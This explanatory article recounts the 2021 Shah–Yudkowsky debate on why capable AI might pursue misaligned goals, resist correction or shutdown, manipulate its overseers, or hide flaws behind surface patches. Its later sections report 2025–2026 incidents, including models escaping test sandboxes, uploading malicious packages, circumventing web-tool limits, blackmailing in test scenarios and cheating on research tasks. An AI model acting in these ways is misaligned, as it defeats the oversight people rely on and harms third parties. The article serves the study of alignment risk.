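# Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue on how AI alignment could fail

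## The conversation and the argument it examined

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers, or humanity at large, want. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is and what happens if nobody solves it. In November 2021, two of them, Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated in a chatroom over parts of three days whether very capable AI would by default end up with goals that lead to human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the log on 28 February 2022 as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*.

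Shah worked on DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can learn and reason across most domains as people do. According to *Rohin Shah*, a profile by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, he had spent his PhD on systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at the start what that person wants. He also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research for others in the field. Colleagues knew him as a relative optimist. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an earlier interview, he had expressed more confidence than MIRI's researchers that AI developers could fix problems as they came up.

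Yudkowsky had worked on AI alignment for about two decades and had grown steadily gloomier. By September 2021, according to MIRI's summary, he found the situation "incredibly grim". He thought the field had made almost no progress, and he had no promising research ideas of his own left.

Their exchange closed the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of chat logs in which MIRI's researchers argued with people from other AI safety and forecasting groups. MIRI deliberately left the logs raw. The series began on 5 September with a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Shah became involved on 6 November, when he emailed both men his draft newsletter summary of their debate and asked whether he had misrepresented them. Corrections went back and forth until 8 November. Meanwhile, Shah and Yudkowsky argued directly in chats on 6, 7 and 13 November, and they later added written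 follow-ups. Yudkowsky wrote the last long one because he did not want the series to end on a major question he had not answered. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, also took part, and for much of 7 November he answered Shah more than Yudkowsky did.

### Training a system and then using it on something else

Most of the argument concerns how developers train AI systems without writing goals into them. Suppose a company wants an AI that answers email. Its engineers start with a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that together turn an incoming message into a reply. At first the numbers are random and the replies are gibberish. People rate the replies, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts each number slightly in the direction that should improve the rating. After a great many shifts the replies are good, and the network is left with whatever internal machinery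 happened to score well.

Two different kinds of machinery could have earned those ratings. One might produce replies that help the person who wrote in, and the other might produce replies that please the rater. The replies to everyday email would be nearly the same, so the ratings don't show which kind the system has. Then the company puts the system in charge of a drug trial. Researchers call a task like this out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the situations the system trained on. If the drug fails, a helpful report will differ from a pleasing one. A system that still pursues what its developers meant is aligned, and one that competently pursues something else is misaligned. Yudkowsky fears a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

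### The argument in four steps

Shah condensed what Yudkowsky had told Ngo into four steps. The first is that people will very likely keep improving AI until somebody has AGI, and from then on either a careless actor destroys the world or somebody uses AI to carry out a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. Yudkowsky's example for Ngo was to build self-replicating nanosystems and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI systems run. He chose this example to convey the scale and did not plan to do it. The claim that one of these two outcomes must happen depends on the technology spreading, since otherwise a careful developer could wait. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too.

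This premise sets a high bar for usefulness. In a comment on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem, before the world ends, but he was not fine with an AI designing nanomachinery. He thought only the nanomachinery offered a path to a pivotal act. In his view, an AI can therefore be superhuman at something hard and still be of no help in preventing catastrophe.

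The argument next holds that a plan for such an act must work even when suppliers fail, people object and the first design does not work. The simplest way to produce such a plan is to forecast what might happen, weigh the consequences, look for obstacles and search for routes around them. Participants in the series called this "consequentialist" reasoning, a term unrelated here to the ethical theory of that name. MIRI quotes Yudkowsky's description of a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". Shah's summary characterised the deep learning systems of 2021 as long lists of shallow rules of thumb, which would probably not be enough to produce such a plan.

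The argument's third step introduces the risk of extinction. Developers select for systems that can do impressive things, and if consequentialist planning is the only way to keep doing more impressive things, selection will eventually produce it. But Shah wrote that selecting for ability "does not constrain the goals towards which those plans are aimed". The email system is a small-scale example. Most goals also share certain sub-goals, because a system can usually achieve more of what it is pursuing if nobody switches it off and it controls more resources. A capable planner with nearly any goal would then have reason to treat people as an obstacle, and a search that is good at overcoming obstacles would find plans for overcoming people too.

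This step has a gap, and much of the later conversation is about it. If training doesn't determine which goal a system ends up with, we still don't know which goal will result or how often it will be lethal. Concluding that the result will probably be fatal requires some further reason to think that acceptable goals are rare among those that training would actually produce.

The last step of the argument is that none of the methods people have suggested seems to avert the outcome. Ngo had proposed that people might use AIs too weak to destroy the world to do better alignment research, or build an AI that only states plans and never executes them. They might also constrain an AI's reasoning, or build one whose aim is to produce plans with certain properties, such as deference to its user. Yudkowsky rejected the research assistant outright. An AI good enough at alignment research to make a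 difference would already be dangerous, he wrote, and asking for a safely weak system to do world-saving work was like asking for "nonwet water". He thought separating planning from execution helped little, because people carrying out a plan they do not understand can be led to extinction by the plan itself, and plans too weak to do that would also be too weak to save anybody. He accepted that constrained or deferential minds are possible, but thought them hard to build because constraints and deference tend to weaken the reasoning that makes the AI useful. He did not expect the first AGI to be like that.

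Ngo also had corrections. He disliked the label "narrow AI" for what he had in mind, which included quite general systems that answer questions without acting. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences too, and that one human cannot destroy the world alone. He thought the useful question was how much a system could do while staying below the level of intelligence and agency at which it becomes lethal. He also disowned a reassuring claim in Shah's draft, that people would carry out an AI's plans for saving the world but not its plans for destroying it. He thought plenty of people would be willing to carry out the destructive plans.

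### "Main argument" and "by default"

Before discussing the summary's content, Yudkowsky objected to Shah's description of the four steps as Yudkowsky's "main argument". He asked people not to use that phrase unless he had used it himself. He said his answers were "customized for Richard Ngo's questions" and that another questioner would have drawn out different ones. Shah agreed to change the wording, but asked whether refuting the four steps would make Yudkowsky much more hopeful, or would barely matter because they were one of several independent routes to the same conclusion. Shah did not get an answer, and when the Alignment Newsletter (2022) published the summary in January, the wording was "His argument in this dialogue".

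If many separate lines of reasoning lead Yudkowsky to expect disaster, then a critic who refutes the four steps has answered few of his reasons. That may be an accurate account of how he thinks, since *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list with no single main argument. It also makes his overall confidence hard for others to test. Over the following week, Shah tried to find out what that confidence rested on, partly to overcome this difficulty.

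Yudkowsky's other correction was to the conclusion. Shah had written that we should expect an existential catastrophe unless people found some way to control what goals the AI's plans serve. Yudkowsky rejected the "unless" clause because he did not divide up the problem that way and because it ruled out every other kind of solution in advance. He suggested saying instead that we should expect an existential catastrophe "by default". Shah asked whether the sentence about goals in the third step also needed changing, since something like it seemed essential. The log contains no reply, and the newsletter kept the sentence.

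Saying that catastrophe will happen "by default" leaves room for a remedy, but it still treats catastrophe as the expected outcome and survival as what needs explaining. Shah has continued to reject that expectation. In December 2025, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the existing arguments make catastrophe plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, but that none is compelling enough to make him expect it by default.

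### Where Shah disagreed

Shah was not defending the view that powerful AI would be harmless. He declared himself in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that high-impact plans require it and that people will build systems capable of such plans. His disagreements were three:

- Partial measures, such as an AI that states plans without executing them, may hold until AI is capable enough for a pivotal act.
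- The planning may turn out to be aimed at a goal good enough to avoid catastrophe, even if developers put little effort into alignment.
- People will coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest steps.

Shah called the first two of the three hopes "non-trivially probable". Even a claim this modest can seriously challenge a very confident opponent. Shah needed only a reasonable chance that at least one hope would succeed, while someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain has to believe that all three will almost surely fail.

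The series offers some evidence against Shah's view of coordination. Ngo had also begun more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people might agree not to use the riskiest systems. In a closing comment, he reported that his debate with Yudkowsky had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it is to coordinate. Yudkowsky's ideas about the nature of intelligence moved him less. He found them not too implausible, but not compelling enough to justify how heavily Yudkowsky relied on them.

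### Who was being vague?

Shah had ended his draft by wishing that Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent longer on whether a fairly safe AI could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky opened the first chat by asking what that would look like concretely. He expected no good answer, because he thought people could stay optimistic about AGI only while describing it abstractly. For example, an optimist might propose "an AGI that just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, the optimist imagines it handing over recipes for nanotechnology and says it is powerful enough to change everything. When asked how safe it is, the same optimist imagines it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem and says it is perfectly safe. Yudkowsky's point was that the optimist could not give both answers about the same imagined AGI.

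Shah thought the suspicion was reasonable in general but denied that it applied to him. He suggested that an AI assistant could inspect the inside of another neural network and label its parts in terms people understand, or rewrite the network as readable code. It could also search for inputs that make another AI do something people would rate as bad. Developers could then train on those inputs or use them as a test. Yudkowsky replied that these belonged with the clever ideas already on his own list. He said that "AIs helping us with alignment" might mean a brilliant AI that hands over the textbook of the future, which would be powerful and lethal; help with literature reviews, which would be safe and trivial; or further attempts to translate the network's "giant inscrutable matrices" into human language, which he had never expected to be enough. Shah said he meant the last and agreed that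 it was good to distinguish the three.

So the demand for detail was somewhat useful here, but it is weaker evidence that the optimists are wrong. Yudkowsky predicted that any example would strike him as either too weak to matter or too strong to be safe. That follows only if no example could be both strong enough to matter and weak enough to be safe, which was the point in dispute. Shah said much the same before he gave his examples. He expected Yudkowsky to dismiss them because Yudkowsky thought alignment was far harder than he did, and he suggested that perhaps they should talk about that.

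Shah also made the same complaint about stories of doom, which seemed to him just as short of detail, though in a different place. He had no objection to the ending, in which a misaligned superintelligence designs a pathogen or masters nanotechnology. But he never heard how people had built the superintelligence, or why it had come out misaligned enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky answered that he had "a boundless supply of greater concrete detail for the asking".

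Yudkowsky would not describe any route to superintelligence that he thought might work and was not already very obvious. When Shah asked on 13 November which wrong goal the AI in such a story would be pursuing, Yudkowsky said that this would be very hard to guess in advance, and offered to make up "some weird false specifics". Shah accepted that good concrete stories might be unavailable in such a case, and said that their absence would not mean anyone was safe. This is a fair concession, and it makes the missing detail poor evidence for either side.

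The stories were still useful because a listener could stop one at the step that looked wrong. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety research who was following the chat, said that progress had felt more tangible while the two were working through a story. Yudkowsky had based that story on MuZero, an existing DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games without being told the rules, and supposed that something a lot like it scaled.

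## Whether early failures would be seen, and whether seeing them would help

Shah first asked what the scaled-up system would train on. He imagined a robot that gathers data in the real world and earns a reward whenever the number in a bank account goes up. Yudkowsky supposed broader training for the system, which he called Something Zero. Naive developers would have it play all the video games, predict all the text and images, solve randomly generated computer puzzles and do simple physical tasks with robots and webcams.

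### What happens to Something Zero

In the story, people are having a long argument about whether to let the system trade stocks. Meanwhile, the researchers keep finding ways to make it do more with less computing power. Then it starts talking at people and visibly trying to manipulate them, which causes "an enormous fuss".

Shah asked what had caused the manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that it came from three gains combined. Playing many games has made the system a much better planner, puzzles and physical tasks have made it better at joining what it knows into one coherent picture, and hundreds of terabytes of web text have taught it a good deal about people, whom he called the "Things That Generate Text". The system works out that what people do affects how well some of its tasks go, so it starts making plans to affect them. Yudkowsky saw this as an outgrowth of ordinary game-playing.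 A program that masters Super Mario Bros. has to learn how a Goomba, a small walking enemy, affects what appears on the screen, and plan around it. People are more complicated than Goombas and make plans of their own. He also offered a shorter route, in which somebody trains the system to write code alongside programmers and it practices manipulating them.

Shah doubted this would happen as quickly as Yudkowsky seemed to believe, but he expected it to happen eventually and did not think this was their main disagreement.

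Yudkowsky never described in detail what follows the fuss. He offered a choice between a version in which humanity dies with "an unrealistic amount of dignity" and a realistic one in which it dies much faster, and said he would assume the first. Shah wanted more about the earlier part instead. When they returned to the aftermath, Yudkowsky said in one sentence that the developers know they are looking at a warning sign, meaning early and survivable evidence that the AI is misaligned, but cannot fix the underlying problem, and AGI keeps getting easier for others to develop.

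### What the developers can do about it

That sentence answers three separate questions: whether misalignment shows early, whether developers take it seriously, and whether they can repair the cause. Yudkowsky granted that it could show early by putting a visible sign in the story. For the sake of argument, he also granted that developers would take it seriously. He set the story at DeepMind, where he expected at least one person to have read his work. He was not sure that Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, understood the danger, but he was willing to suppose so. He denied only that anyone could repair the cause.

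Shah said he could see how the story ends in catastrophe if the early manipulation does not worry the programmers. He called this a possible crux for the probability of doom, though not "the main action". Neither man gave a probability that warning signs would appear, or that developers would act on them. Yudkowsky called his scenario only "vaguely plausible", so it is a poor source for forecasts about warning signs.

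Shah guessed that the difficulty would be social pressure plus the developers' ability to patch problems so that they look fixed. Suppose the developers of Something Zero collect its manipulative messages, give them bad ratings and run gradient descent until the messages stop. This training equally favours a system that no longer tries to steer people and one that steers them in ways the raters don't notice, and in both cases the warning sign disappears. Yudkowsky agreed that the easy fixes would remove only the visible symptom, but he thought the trouble went deeper. He said that even developers who understood that surface patches are lethal could do nothing "except wait for somebody else to destroy the world instead". One underlying problem, he said, was that the developers had trained the system on a task that wasn't what they really wanted. The only remedy he knew was to train AI for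 work too small to amount to a pivotal act.

Shah replied that if he shared those beliefs about how hard alignment is, and no arrangement to prevent a race was already in place, he would expect trouble too. So the claim that warning signs won't help depends mostly on the claim that no repair exists. If a repair were difficult but possible, a warning sign would give developers a reason to delay the next system and something to experiment on.

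### Inspection and repair

The AI assistants Shah had proposed earlier that day were tools for this job. One would run experiments on a network and label its parts in a suitable form, such as short phrases for a language model, pictures for an image classifier, or paragraphs for concepts that a scientific AI had discovered. People could then trace how the parts work together. Shah thought it might be easier or safer to have a second assistant do the tracing and rewrite the network as Python code.

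The third assistant searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and people could define "bad" by almost any standard they understand. For example, a chatbot might have to avoid a subject the user has ruled out, even when raising it would be in the user's interest. Shah thought an AI could learn a lot about matching a network's activity to human concepts without being especially general or good at planning.

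Yudkowsky estimated that testing sixty of his own ideas of this kind might yield three that worked, at the usual success rate of 5%. He expected the world to end anyway, because better inspection would leave people "looking at stronger evidence that our systems are planning to kill us" with no way to make the systems stop. This is a reasonable objection to the first two proposals, which can only reveal problems. Shah pointed out that the third also changes the system, since developers can train on the bad inputs that the search finds. He expected Yudkowsky to dismiss this as "playing tricks with loss functions", the measures of error that gradient descent reduces.

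The conversation moved on before Yudkowsky explained why such training would fail. The following year, he argued in *AGI Ruin* that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Experiments could measure how much of each developers get, at least in systems too weak to be dangerous. Developers can also keep some inspection tools out of training. Shah had suggested using the bad inputs as a test of other alignment methods, and a developer whose system fails that test can discard the method and try another. Repeating this often enough would eventually select for systems that fool the test, though probably far more slowly than training on it directly.

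### Rockets and the first try

On 7 November, Ngo remarked that whenever he thought Yudkowsky was calling something impossible, Yudkowsky would say it was possible, just very hard. Yudkowsky added that it was hard "to do correctly on your first try when a failed attempt kills you".

Yudkowsky compared the problem to rocketry. Rockets can explode without any unusual blunder because the strains and temperatures inside them are large compared with what the materials can bear. Engineers have to constrain every part of the design to prevent an explosion, and the first four launches still blow up. Their mistakes also don't tend to cancel out, because when they are wrong about a rocket, they don't find that the steel was stronger than they thought. Yudkowsky concluded that a good forecaster in such a field must be pessimistic enough to be pleasantly surprised about half the time, and that this much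 pessimism looks bizarre to everyone else.

People can usually learn how hard a problem is by failing at it. A founder whose first company fails starts the second with a better idea of what is hard. Yudkowsky thought that optimists about alignment were at the cheerful beginning of the same cycle, but that their first failure would kill everyone. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they tried ideas and saw them fail. He withdrew the offer once he realised that the failure Yudkowsky meant was a superintelligence killing everybody, because nobody would be alive to collect.

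The rocket comparison is a good reason to expect a first full attempt to go wrong. But rocket engineers also fire engines on test stands and fly small rockets before large ones, and much of what they learn is useful on launch day. Shah raised the separate question of whether weak AI systems can be used in the same way to learn about strong ones.

He distinguished two things that "first try" could mean. The first is that when people build a superintelligence they cannot control, and its alignment has failed, they die. Shah called this clearly true, and it is Yudkowsky's view as well. The second is that nothing people do with weaker, controllable systems will tell them much about that situation. Shah mostly disagreed with this, but he said that if Yudkowsky and Soares believed it, that would go a long way towards explaining their confidence in doom. He could think of three grounds for it:

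- Weaker systems may respond well to alignment methods only because they still lack the core of general intelligence.
- They may be misaligned already, and behave well in order to survive until they can turn on people.
- AI may improve so quickly that there is little time to study the most capable systems that are still safe.

Yudkowsky answered that early failures do teach something. The organisers of the Dartmouth project, a plan drafted in 1955 for a summer of research on artificial intelligence, learned from its failure that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but the failure "didn't show them the correct way to build AGI in 1957". He therefore did not fully hold the second view. He thought that people learn from failure how hard a problem is long before they learn how to solve it. But AI researchers after Dartmouth had decades of further failures to learn from, and they eventually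 built very capable systems. The example mainly illustrates that learning takes time, so it supports the last of Shah's three grounds much better than the other two.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky earlier in the MIRI series, drew the same distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the idea that they cannot learn from experiments and failures before it. In most engineering, people have to fix a product that does not work before they can go on. Christiano worried that AI developers can build more capable systems without having solved alignment, and that they have no clear way to tell which small-scale failures resemble the large one. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but had a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

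### Visible failures in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, developers had real examples of AI systems misbehaving in plain sight. In July, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its own model, Claude, and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. A fourth was discovered in August.

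Anthropic assessed the incidents in September. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that this was a simulation. Researchers then re-ran the model from various points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real. It became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

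Anthropic had mixed success at detection. It found and published the incidents, but its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the fourth incident had happened in January. Warning signs can evidently also be hard to interpret, even when the whole record is available. In July the company called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, then withdrew that judgement in September after concluding that the models had read the evidence in ways that suited the task. It also found that a new monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

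The assessment also contains some evidence of repair. In a re-creation of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time. Adding more alignment training also reduced the biased reasoning on a test outside the training set. But Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

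These failures also differed from Something Zero's. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or had tried to escape oversight. The models were reckless in pursuing a task that people had given them, whereas Yudkowsky fears a system with a goal of its own, for reasons covered in the next section.

The events Anthropic disclosed in October were milder. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information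 about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

In this case, detection came after the failure. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic responded by cutting web access in all its internal tests. A model without a connection cannot send the police a false tip, but it may be just as likely to send one when the connection returns. Containment does not repair the model, but it is still useful because it gives researchers time to look for a repair.

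The companies' reaction falls between the two that Shah and Yudkowsky discussed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that neither is stopping. The developers took the signs seriously enough to change their plans, but kept building more capable systems without a full explanation of what had gone wrong. This is close to the institutional problem Christiano described.

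Anthropic has come closest to claiming that it fixed a cause in the case of blackmail. In earlier tests, leading models had resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts in invented scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes that Claude learned the behaviour from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says that newer models no longer show it. This is hard to check. Anthropic declined to report full results from these scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, according to a passage of the model's documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, so the company did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. This makes the second of Shah's grounds more credible,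 since good behaviour under test may depend on recognising the test, but it is not evidence that the model was waiting for a chance to turn on anyone. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog acknowledged the progress on blackmail and described new failures, including agents that altered records and hid a code change.

### AI agents that repair other models

The most direct test of Shah's hope for AI assistance came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each team of five AI agents a small open model and one of ten failures to reduce, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, power-seeking and exploiting a flawed measure of success. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received scores on three to five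 public tests. It could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. The researchers barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour and rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. A patch fitted only to the visible tests should have failed on the hidden ones, so in that narrow sense the method is more than a surface patch. When the agents had only one test to work on, their methods did not generalise in this way. Using a wider range of tests seems to account for much of the generalisation, which is encouraging for Shah's proposal to search widely for bad inputs and train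 on them.

The training repaired the models' behaviour, though, and the experiment cannot establish that it removed the cause. Chen and colleagues scored what the models did and chose failures that public tests already measured. The main experiments used small models, but the researchers also had agents work on two much larger open models and on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In the Claude trial, about 2,400 training examples brought the model close to the released version's scores on the ten failures, so the approach works on more than very weak systems. None of these models is superintelligent, however, so the results do not settle Shah's first ground, that systems may respond well only because they still lack the core of general intelligence.

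The agents' best methods outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents also needed monitoring, because they cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by building training data to imitate the test or by concealing a step that broke the rules. Those runs were excluded.

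Catching this was relatively easy because the agents had fixed rules to follow and hidden tests to pass. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines research that has no such tests and that people have to judge themselves. It argues that even AI systems with no wish to sabotage the research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then build the next system in the mistaken belief that they had aligned it.

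## Why Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to have the wrong goals

Developers who repair every failure they find in testing still have to hope that the repairs hold in situations they never tested. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed this problem on 6 November, using an example Shah made up on the spot. In it, a system like Something Zero learns to act well on the internet. It reads a tweet or an email that a user might have seen and writes a reply, and the user says whether the reply is good, or which of two replies is better. The system trains on a wide range of such exercises, none of them about nanosystems, and people then ask it to design nanosystems.

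Yudkowsky did not think developers could avoid this jump by training on nanosystems directly. He argued that they can't collect a billion designs and give low scores to the ones that wiped out humanity, because the first design from a superintelligent system would kill everyone who could score it. Even if people survived to score the designs, there might be no good ones to reward, and people might not be able to tell good designs from bad.

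Developers therefore have to train the AI in what he called "weak-safe" domains, where it is too weak to do serious harm or to fool the people grading it. A pivotal act is far outside that training distribution. By the time the system attempts one, its own thinking is also far outside that distribution, so any habit of deferring to people that it learned in training has to keep working in a very different mind.

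Shah agreed that nothing here guarantees safety, but he saw nothing that guarantees failure either. Nobody would accept, he argued, that training a robot to drive only blue cars makes it bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky agreed that abilities can carry over to new situations, since humans evolved on the savannah and can work in a vacuum. But he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." By corrigibility he meant accepting correction and shutdown even when the builders got the AI's goals wrong. On this view, an AI that deferred to people when handling email would plan just as well when designing nanosystems, but would no longer defer to them.

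Soares argued that the difference arises because every training task, whether playing a video game or writing an email, rewards the same general habits of forecasting and finding ways around obstacles. These habits have fairly simple mathematical descriptions, and training constantly reinforces them. The values people want the AI to pursue are not built into the tasks in the same way. They have no simple boundary, and training shapes them only indirectly.

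Shah objected that a lot of human values are implicit in internet text, and that training on human ratings is fairly close to training on values. A system that can predict how people will reply to a broken promise has learned something about promises. A week later he added that an AGI would already understand the concepts people use, and asked whether it would be so shocking if gradient descent connected those concepts to the AGI's goals in the right way.

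Language models have since borne out the part of this about understanding what people value. But an AI could understand people's values without sharing them, as a con artist does, and Soares can restate his point as one about motivation: training pushes towards competence more consistently than towards any particular goal. That is a good reason to expect competence to carry over to new situations better than goals do, but it doesn't tell us how much better, or whether human ratings push hard enough to make up for the difference.

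### Why accepting correction goes against the grain

Yudkowsky also thought that corrigibility was "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with the kind of planning that makes an AI useful. He referred Shah to Soares's example of a planner that has to get a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. The planner looks for anything that could let fog in and prevents it. If people might fill the room with fog, it would plan to stop them too, even without any hostility toward them. To make it leave people alone, someone would have to add an exception to a method that otherwise treats all obstacles alike.

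MIRI had tried to write that exception down using expected utility, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, in which an agent gives each outcome a number and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. An AI that assigns 10 to finishing its work and 0 to being off has a reason to disable its off switch. If its designers raise the value of being off to 20, it has a reason to press the switch itself or frighten somebody into pressing it. The designers can instead raise the value of being off by exactly what the AI would lose from a shutdown, so that it doesn't care either way. But then it plans as if nobody will ever press the switch, and it will accept absurd odds in a bet that nobody will.

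Soares listed failures of these kinds and a stranger one. An AI that is supposed to respect people's objections might scan a person's brain against their will, destroying it, and then ignore protests from the person's colleagues because it has already learned from the scan anything they could tell it. MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict was only superficial, but "we failed," Soares wrote. According to Yudkowsky, visitors to MIRI's workshops also failed.

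This is decent evidence that the problem is hard, but a few researchers failing to find a solution doesn't come close to proving that none exists. Their work also concerned agents that maximise an explicit utility function, and a trained neural network may not be one. Shah said he was relatively optimistic largely because he doubted that an AGI must be coherent enough to prevent corrigibility from working. Soares mentioned a hope of this kind, for an AI that does what a deferential assistant would do at every small step of its thinking and has no overall goal that could conflict with deference. He thought somebody with real mastery of minds could plausibly build one, but that ordinary training would favour thinking organised around a goal.

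### An AI that has to find out what people want

Shah gave his own example of an AI that defers to humans without an added exception. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the AI tries to maximise a human's utility function, which it must infer from the human's behaviour. Such an AI would ask the most informative questions and take great care before doing anything irreversible, because this is the best way to achieve its goal.

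An example with invented numbers, which neither man used, shows how this works. The AI is considering an action that the person would value at either +10 or −10. Asking first subtracts 1 from the score. If the person says no, the AI does nothing and scores 0, minus the 1 for asking.

| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
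| 60% | 2 | 5 | Ask |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | Act |

At 60% confidence, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, while asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5. The AI therefore asks, without having been specifically programmed to. This supports Shah's claim that a powerful planner can, without contradiction, be careful and keep learning what people want. Above 90% confidence, however, the AI acts without asking, even if it is wrong. If a mistaken assumption has made it 99% confident in a harmful action, it goes ahead and loses 10, which is the case Yudkowsky wanted corrigibility for.

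Shah agreed that a CIRL agent would eventually refuse to let people switch it off, but he didn't see why it wouldn't have learned what they wanted by then. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows, or will know, what starting assumptions would lead an AI from observing people to what they truly want. With the wrong assumptions, a weak CIRL agent still grabs the hand of somebody about to fall off a cliff, because saving the person probably scores better than letting them fall. A stronger one has more options and finds things it values far more than people. If the assumptions were right, the AI would not need to be corrigible, since it could safely ignore everyone and do good.

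Ngo was also unimpressed by an AI asking people what they want. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, scouts and plays cautiously while it is unsure how to win, and nobody would say that this makes it good. Shah accepted that any agent behaves this way when it is uncertain about something it cares about. He claimed only that learning what people want is compatible with powerful planning, and Yudkowsky agreed.

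Much of the disagreement came from different uses of the word "corrigibility". Shah used it for an AI that works out what people want. Nate Soares explained that corrigibility was for "surviving your civilization's inability to do the job right on the first try". The next morning Shah wrote that the distinction between surviving a mistaken goal and learning the right one was new to him, and that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) helps only with learning the right goal.

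Shah later corrected a second misunderstanding. He had thought Yudkowsky meant that any workable plan for nanosystems is dangerous, whoever wrote it, which seemed obviously false to him if the planner meant well. Yudkowsky and Soares then said that they could help an alien civilisation on its own terms but would not want to. Shah realised that the danger lay in a planner with the wrong goals, which could pick a plan that reads well and still kills everyone. Soares similarly said that aiming a powerful planner is the hard part, and that most of the problem is solved once somebody has one that reliably does what it is told in a corrigible way.

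### The charge of circularity

On 13 November, Shah asked why the AI would have the wrong goal. Yudkowsky began with MuZero, which he said would remove humans for the same reason it stomps a Goomba, because it has a goal and they are in the way. Shah agreed that this would happen if the goal was misaligned, but asked what the goal was and how training had produced it.

Yudkowsky argued that a language model good enough to predict what scientists write must do science internally, which means setting goals and working backwards from them. Shah asked why human scientists don't take over the world in order to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky answered that most aren't clever enough to do so, and that people do science for the sake of other goals, which they try not to undermine in the process. Shah replied that the AI's other goals are then what matter, and that Yudkowsky hadn't said what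 they would be.

Shah concluded that he kept getting a circular argument. He would ask why the AI has misaligned goals, and the answer would describe the deep patterns of thought behind its abilities and point out that, given a misaligned goal, they would produce a plan to kill people. He could think of four arguments that were not circular, though he did not say he accepted them:

- Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned.
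- Human feedback is unlikely to specify the right goal, and small errors are fatal.
- An AI with almost any goal might behave well until it is strong enough to stop.
- Humans, the one existing example of such an intelligence, do not share the "goal" of the process that made them.

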